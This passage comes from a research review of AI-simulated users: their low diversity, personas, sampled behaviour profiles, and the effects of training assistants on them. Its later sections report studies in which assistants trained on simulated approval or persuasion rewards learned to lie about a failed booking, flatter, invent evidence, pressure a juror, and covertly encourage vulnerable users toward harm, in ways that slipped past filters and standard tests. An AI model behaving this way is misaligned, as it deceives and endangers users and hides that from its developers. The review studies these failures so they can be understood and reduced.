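| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Coding | 0.246 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Writing | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM | Writing | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Coding | 0.297 | 0.346 |

If the clusters stay the same, a mixture's distance from real users can't exceed the average of its two members' distances. The mixture beats the better member only if the two make different mistakes. Gemma and Claude Haiku behaved similarly, so adding Haiku, which was further from real users, made the mixture worse than Gemma alone. Even the best mixture removed less than a tenth of the excess over the real users' 0.028.

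Mixing models did not help in the word task. Qiu and colleagues assigned each of the 106 people to a randomly chosen model and repeated this 1,000 times. The mixtures averaged 179 different words, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. For a typical pair of models, about three-quarters of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one.

Different models differ from each other much less than people do. In Mehri and colleagues' study, 30% of the comparisons between two simulators gave a divergence below 0.10. Shared training data or similar training as assistants could explain this, and adding a second model doesn't remove either one.

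### Do personas widen behaviour?

Developers often use personas to add variety, as Suh and colleagues did, but varied personas don't guarantee varied behaviour. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) cites a finding that models with distinct profiles still converge on a narrow range of behaviour. In Pohl and colleagues' study, removing personas had no consistent effect on average changes in belief.

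Triaridis and colleagues tested personas from PersonaHub, a very large collection of invented people, after selecting those that suited coding tasks. They compared these with profiles drawn from real behaviour. Each cell gives the divergence from real users, with coverage in brackets:

| Simulator | Plain prompt | PersonaHub persona | Sampled behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 (63%) | 0.537 (59%) | 0.309 (78%) |
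| GPT-4o | 0.636 (30%) | 0.653 (26%) | 0.366 (73%) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.607 (40%) | 0.617 (36%) | 0.328 (78%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 (39%) | 0.606 (42%) | 0.298 (78%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.587 (46%) | 0.616 (40%) | 0.532 (56%) |

The personas made four of the five simulators slightly less like real users and hardly changed the fifth. A persona such as "a data analyst at a hospital" gives little indication of whether the person writes in full sentences or explains what went wrong, so the model falls back on its usual behaviour. (The divergences are higher than in the original study, probably because the goals and the assistant were different, so only comparisons within the table are safe.)

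To build the better profiles, GPT-5 mini compared small groups of real coding conversations and listed how the users differed. It then labelled 600 conversations with these attributes. A program creates each simulated user by drawing one attribute at a time, based on how common each attribute is among real users who share the ones already drawn. For example, if terse real users rarely say thank you, terse simulated users will rarely say it either.

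More detail did not add more variety. A list of 465 attributes worked about as well as a list of 84.

### Behaviour and wording

A persona can also change how users phrase things without changing what they do. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured phrasing and behaviour separately in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*. Models wrote one description of each user's task and another of the user's behaviour, and GPT-5.4 mini played the user with or without the behavioural description. Wording overlap is how much each simulated conversation repeats phrases from the others, so lower is better.

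| Who wrote the descriptions | Behaviour gap, task only | With behaviour | Wording overlap, task only | With behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.389 | 0.315 | 0.257 | 0.227 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.356 | 0.338 | 0.256 | 0.217 |
| UserRepGen | 0.354 | 0.273 | 0.246 | 0.192 |

All three sets of behavioural descriptions reduced both the overlap in wording and the gap in behaviour. The descriptions from the model trained by reinforcement learning reduced the overlap by 15% but the gap by only 5%. UserRepGen's descriptions reduced both by more than a fifth.

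UserRepGen is the same Qwen model after a different kind of training. Other models play a user from its description, compare the result with the original conversation and report what the description left out. UserRepGen then learns to write the corrected description on the first attempt. Its descriptions contain more instructions that a simulator can act on, such as to add constraints one by one instead of all at the start. They also average 148 words, against 101 for the other two, so the extra length may have helped.

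These figures are less certain than those from the May study. The test had only 700 conversations for 500 clusters, so chance alone could produce a gap of perhaps 0.2. Two of the seven sources of "original" conversations were themselves simulated.

Another test in the same paper used 147 people who had each had at least two conversations. Simulated users were much more like the real ones when the model was given a behavioural description, even one taken from a stranger's conversation, than when it was given none. A description taken from another conversation by the same person helped only a little more. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model act less like an assistant, and far less of it from capturing what distinguishes one person from another.

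### Can prompting, sampling or training restore variety?

Anthis and colleagues agree that simulated people are too uniform but think the problem can be solved. They argue that most studies have used only a few of the available methods, and the results with sampled behaviour support their view.

One proposal is to put much more information about a real person in the prompt. Anthis and colleagues point to Park et al. (2024), a study that interviewed 1,052 people for up to two hours each. Given the transcripts, a model predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers two weeks earlier did. This is good evidence that detailed prompts preserve differences between people. However, answering a survey differs from conversing with an assistant, and the method needs a long interview for every simulated user.

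Developers can also raise the model's temperature setting, which makes less likely words more probable. If a model gives two replies probabilities of 90% and 10%, doubling the temperature changes them to 75% and 25%. But the setting applies to every word, so it can make each user erratic, impatient in one message and patient in the next, without making users differ from one another. Anthis and colleagues suggest choosing a person's general traits with a lot of randomness and the details with less.

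Asking a model directly for the spread of answers in a population has worked poorly so far. Steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, have shown some promise for political attitudes, but Anthis and colleagues recommend caution until there is more validation.

Another approach is to search for better personas automatically. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) has a coding agent repeatedly revise programs that generate personas, selecting for both resemblance to people and coverage of real behaviour. Annotators judged the resulting users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary simulated users. But this rating concerns users one at a time, so it doesn't measure how much they differ from one another.

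A test by Triaridis and colleagues with weather reports suggests that sampling from data helps because a model can describe unusual cases but seldom produces them on its own. GPT-5 mini wrote 300 reports for each of ten cities. When it was given only the city's name, its reports covered 21% of the combinations of temperature, sky, wind and rain or snow that occurred there in a later year. Adding 300 varied reports to the prompt raised this only to 24%. When a program drew the weather from past frequencies and the model only described it, coverage rose to 68%.

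The same division of labour worked for four of the five user simulators. The fifth, GPT-5 mini, improved much less, perhaps because it followed the sampled profiles less closely. The profiles and the test conversations came from WildChat, so the experiment shows that a simulator can recover the variety of a population whose behaviour is already recorded. A developer building an assistant for hospital patients would have no such record until patients had used something similar.

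## What happens to an assistant trained on simulated users?

An assistant can learn to do much better with a role-playing simulator without becoming any better for people. Training with a fine-tuned simulator has produced a modest improvement that people notice. When the reward depends on a simulated user's approval or change of belief, assistants have learned to lie, flatter and invent evidence.

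### One assistant, several simulators

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, and changed only the simulator each copy talked to. All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model, either given role-playing instructions or fine-tuned on WildChat. LLM judges supplied the reward.

The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from there.

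| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the role-playing simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator, against the one trained on the role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Participants often described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator as natural and engaged, though some found its replies too long. They liked the other trained assistant's tidy, complete drafts but often called it stiff. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had chosen, so neither conducted a whole conversation on its own. The study is therefore better evidence of which replies people prefer than of whether an assistant's early questions lead to better results later.

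The role-playing simulator in this study had only an instruction, with no persona or real opening message. Suh and colleagues tested those additions on WildBench, 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and LLM judges check it against about 11 requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the original assistant | Requirements met |
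|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing, instruction only | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing, persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Suh and colleagues' personas closed a little under half of the gap in win rates between the plainest simulator and the fine-tuned one. They described behaviour instead of a job or background, which may explain why they helped when PersonaHub's invented people did little to make simulated users more realistic.

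Compared with plain role-playing, fine-tuning the simulator helped most with creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on doing what the user wants. WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because both come from WildChat. But the participants in the writing study, who did not come from WildChat, also preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator.

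Using a larger simulator clearly improved the assistant only if the simulator was fine-tuned. Assistants trained on fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the original assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. For persona simulators built on the newer Qwen3 models, the win rates were 60.0% with 14 billion parameters and 63.3% with 32 billion. In a direct comparison of these last two assistants, the one trained on the larger simulator won 53.3% of the time, with a confidence interval only just above 50%, so size may have helped slightly. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a person.

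### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulators that were not used in its training. One was trained on later WildChat conversations with different chatbots. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained on instruction only | Trained on persona | Trained on fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
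| Role-playing, instruction only | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on the plainest simulator did almost as well as any other when tested with that simulator, but fell nearly ten points behind when tested with either fine-tuned simulator. Dialogue systems trained on rule-based users had shown similar overfitting.

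These tests ranked the assistants correctly but overstated how much training had helped. Even in tests with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained on the plainest simulator scored 12 points higher than the original, yet people liked the two equally. Some of its gain may have come from learning what LLM judges reward.

More varied users can reduce overfitting. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes two agents trained on the same simulator, one at a low temperature and the other at a high one, which makes the user's wording less predictable. The agent trained at low temperature earned higher rewards in training but got worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. The other agent held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it.

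Even a fine-tuned simulator may become less realistic as the assistant's training continues. The simulator learned how people respond to older chatbots, but the assistant keeps changing and leads conversations into situations that the simulator wasn't trained on. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. However, if training never covers more than two turns ahead, the assistant may not learn that a clarifying question helps later in the conversation. Developers could also collect new conversations with people and retrain the simulator, but this would bring back some of the cost that simulation was supposed to avoid.

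All of these results come from English conversations with assistants of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger assistants may already have some of the conversational skills that the training added.

### A simulated user who rates each reply

The simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* write a short private evaluation of the assistant's reply before each message. The evaluation contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few words of feedback. It also records whether the assistant followed the instructions and whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neither. In one example, the simulated user rates a reply 2 out of 5 because the assistant misunderstood their setup, but tells the assistant only to "try something different".

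Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the evaluations used for training, based on WildChat conversations, so they are guesses about what users thought. Training on them still raised the correlation between the simulators' ratings and people's on the 909 human conversations from *SimulatorArena*. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.38 for a simulator with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.40 for one with 12 billion. The increase for the 27-billion-parameter version, from 0.34 to 0.38, was not statistically significant.

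The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant on WildChat tasks with different simulators and sources of reward, and tested it on WildBench:

| Simulator | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | The simulator's own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no evaluations | Separate judge | 40.6% |
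| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | The simulator's own ratings | 41.4% |

The main gain was that training with the last simulator took 55% less computation, because it did not need the separate judge, a larger model than the simulator. The trained assistants differed little in quality. Each figure averages three sets of answers from one trained assistant, so another training run might change the assistants' ranking. The researchers did not test the assistants with people.

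The instructions limit the private thoughts to things a user could notice. This makes the ratings more realistic, but it also means a false claim the user can't check may get the highest rating.

### Training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used the simulated user's approval as the whole reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, then repeatedly collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies and retrained the model on those ratings.

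In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings it learned to play down the risks of harmful plans and to agree with extreme political opinions.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only some of the users approve of being encouraged to do harmful things, such as abusing drugs. These users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

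A small minority of users is enough to make training favour harmful behaviour. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 30% of the time. An assistant that encourages only those two raises its average approval by 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2 percentage points. It loses no approval from the other 98 users, so training rewards even this small rise, which a developer might not notice.

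The safeguards had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Removing conversations that GPT-4o mini classified as harmful stopped the assistant from lying in the booking task, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

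Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and tested no real users. The experiment shows what an assistant can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are.

### Experiments since 2025

Later experiments produced similar behaviour without users designed to be vulnerable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 personas, and the models learned from the texts that most of the audience preferred.

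Misrepresentation, populist rhetoric, political disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour all became more common in both models' texts. Disinformation in social media posts, however, fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. For Qwen it rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a relative increase of 189%, though the share was still small.

People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This improvement carried over to people, while the improvement from the plainest simulator in Suh and colleagues' study did not, possibly because a choice between two pitches is easier to simulate than a conversation. The share of the model's pitches with misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so the result doesn't show that false claims persuaded people.

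Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded an assistant for changing a simulated juror's beliefs. The assistant played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and had a fixed list of evidence. It sent the juror three messages, and the juror gave a probability of conviction after each one. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

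When the juror's belief started at 0.1, training an assistant with 4 billion parameters increased the average rise in that belief from 0.49 to 0.86. The number of claims the assistant made that were not in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The assistant also began to press the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour them over other tactics.

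Penalising the assistant for each dishonest or coercive tactic cut its use of them by more than half, but also made it less persuasive. After training to recognise invented claims, the assistant could identify them almost perfectly, but the tactics it used hardly changed. The study involved no real jurors.

Persuaders can also be rewarded for how much each message changes the listener's belief. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures the simulated listener's belief after every turn, using the language model's internal probabilities. The trained persuader was also effective on listeners played by other models. This may reveal little about people, since models agreed with one another about ChangeMyView replies more than they agreed with real posters.

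*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the same kind of training to teach an assistant to deceive less. A separate judge scores each turn.

A more realistic simulated user would not remove the problem, because real people can also approve of bad advice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour et al. in which GPT-4o gave advice while pursuing a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful. Training with a simulator that reproduced those ratings exactly would have rewarded the harmful advice.

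The source of the feedback also matters. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, raw user feedback seemed to favour replies that could disempower users, such as those that make a value judgement for them. A model trained to score replies for assistant training showed no strong preference for such replies.

### Judging by earlier or later preferences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on simulated customers. Some customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, and others after learning whether the product met their needs. An assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution they wanted.

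The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on later feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The later rating is clearly more useful here, because people had learned more while their requirements stayed the same. The choice is harder when the assistant has changed what the person wants.

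*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. In the paper, θ stands for everything about the user that affects how they evaluate the assistant, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action by the assistant can change both the situation s and the user's θ. The reward for taking action a in situation s and reaching situation s′ is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same action can be good under one θ and bad under another.

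A developer who adds up the rewards must therefore choose whose judgement to use. If the user starts at θ₀, is at θₜ when the assistant acts at step t, and ends at θ_H, three of the options are:

- initial preferences: the sum of R_θ₀(s, a, s′) over all steps
- preferences at the time: the sum of R_θₜ(s, a, s′)
- final preferences: the sum of R_θ_H(s, a, s′)

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He dislikes them at first, but seeing them once makes him a believer who wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to the original Bob, and each one is worth 100 to the believer. If leaving Bob alone is worth 0, the totals over three steps are:

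| | Initial preferences | Preferences at the time | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows conspiracy theories three times | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| Leaves Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it is judged by his initial preferences, but convert him if it is judged by either of the other two measures. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks are closest to using preferences at the time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

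Initial preferences aren't always the right choice either. If Bob had started as a believer, an assistant judged by his initial preferences would keep him one, and would try to convert him back if he changed his mind. A therapy chatbot judged the same way would support a client's unhealthy habits of thought even after the client had begun to question them. Serving initial preferences can even leave someone unhappy with the result. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, so an assistant judged by that ambition pushes him to become one, and he then hates the life.

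Rewarding the assistant only for its next reply does not always help either. It would stop a system scored by Bob's preferences at the time from converting him, because the first exposure lowers its score by 100. But it would encourage clickbait, which attracts users immediately and disappoints them later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or prevent the assistant from doing anything useful. The most cautious objective allows the assistant to act only in ways that every possible version of the user would consider at least as good as doing nothing. The two versions of Bob disagree, so the assistant could not act.

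*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast an assistant may shift a person's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy. Someone must still choose the baseline and decide how to measure the shift.

### A user who yields to anything

Suppose developers reward a health assistant for convincing people that antibiotics don't cure colds. The assistant can repeat a firm warning or explain that colds are caused by viruses. These success rates are invented:

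| Tactic | Simulated users convinced | Real users convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a warning | 90% | 10% |
| Explains the reason | 80% | 40% |

Training favours the warning, which convinces a quarter as many real people. The assistant also gets little practice at answering objections, because the simulated users rarely raise any.

If the assistant's claim were false, most real users would resist the repeated warning, but the 10% who gave in would be harmed. An assistant that could identify those people would have an incentive to use the tactic mainly on them, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations.

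Training an assistant on simulated users who are more sceptical at first can make it give false information more often. Wei and colleagues compared a neutral juror, whose belief began at 0.5, with one they called stubborn, whose belief began at 0.1. After training, the assistant gave false information in 73% of trials with the neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. The stubborn juror could still be persuaded, and finished at about 0.96 on average. Because this juror's belief had further to rise, the assistant could earn a larger reward, and inventing evidence helped it do so.

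### A user whose beliefs never move

A simulated user who can't be persuaded can hide an incentive to manipulate people, because the assistant gets no reward for changing that user's beliefs. If Bob's θ never changed, all three columns of his table would give −300 for showing conspiracy theories. A developer would conclude that training on Bob's approval discourages the assistant from showing them. The incentive to convert people would appear only after release, if the developer continued training on the ratings of real users, whose views can change.

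Training on a user whose beliefs are fixed can also disable a safeguard. Suppose the developer scores each reply by the user's approval minus the size of any change in the user's belief, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A flattering lie earns an approval of 0.9 and would shift a real person's belief by 0.4, while an honest reply earns 0.7 and shifts nothing. With real people, the honest reply scores 0.7 and the lie scores 0.5. If the user's belief is fixed, the penalty is always zero, so the lie scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.7. The developer would record high approval and no change in belief whichever reply the assistant had learned to give.

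If users' beliefs were fixed, helpful influence would look useless too. An assistant that explained why antibiotics don't work on colds would lengthen the conversation without convincing the user, so a penalty for long conversations would teach it to stop explaining.

Developers can catch some manipulation by counting the assistant's tactics as well as measuring the user's reaction. Wei and colleagues could count invented claims because they knew what evidence the prosecutor had, and this would have worked even with a juror who never changed their mind. However, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* cites a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut et al., which found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds, so developers still need to measure the effect of these tactics on real people.
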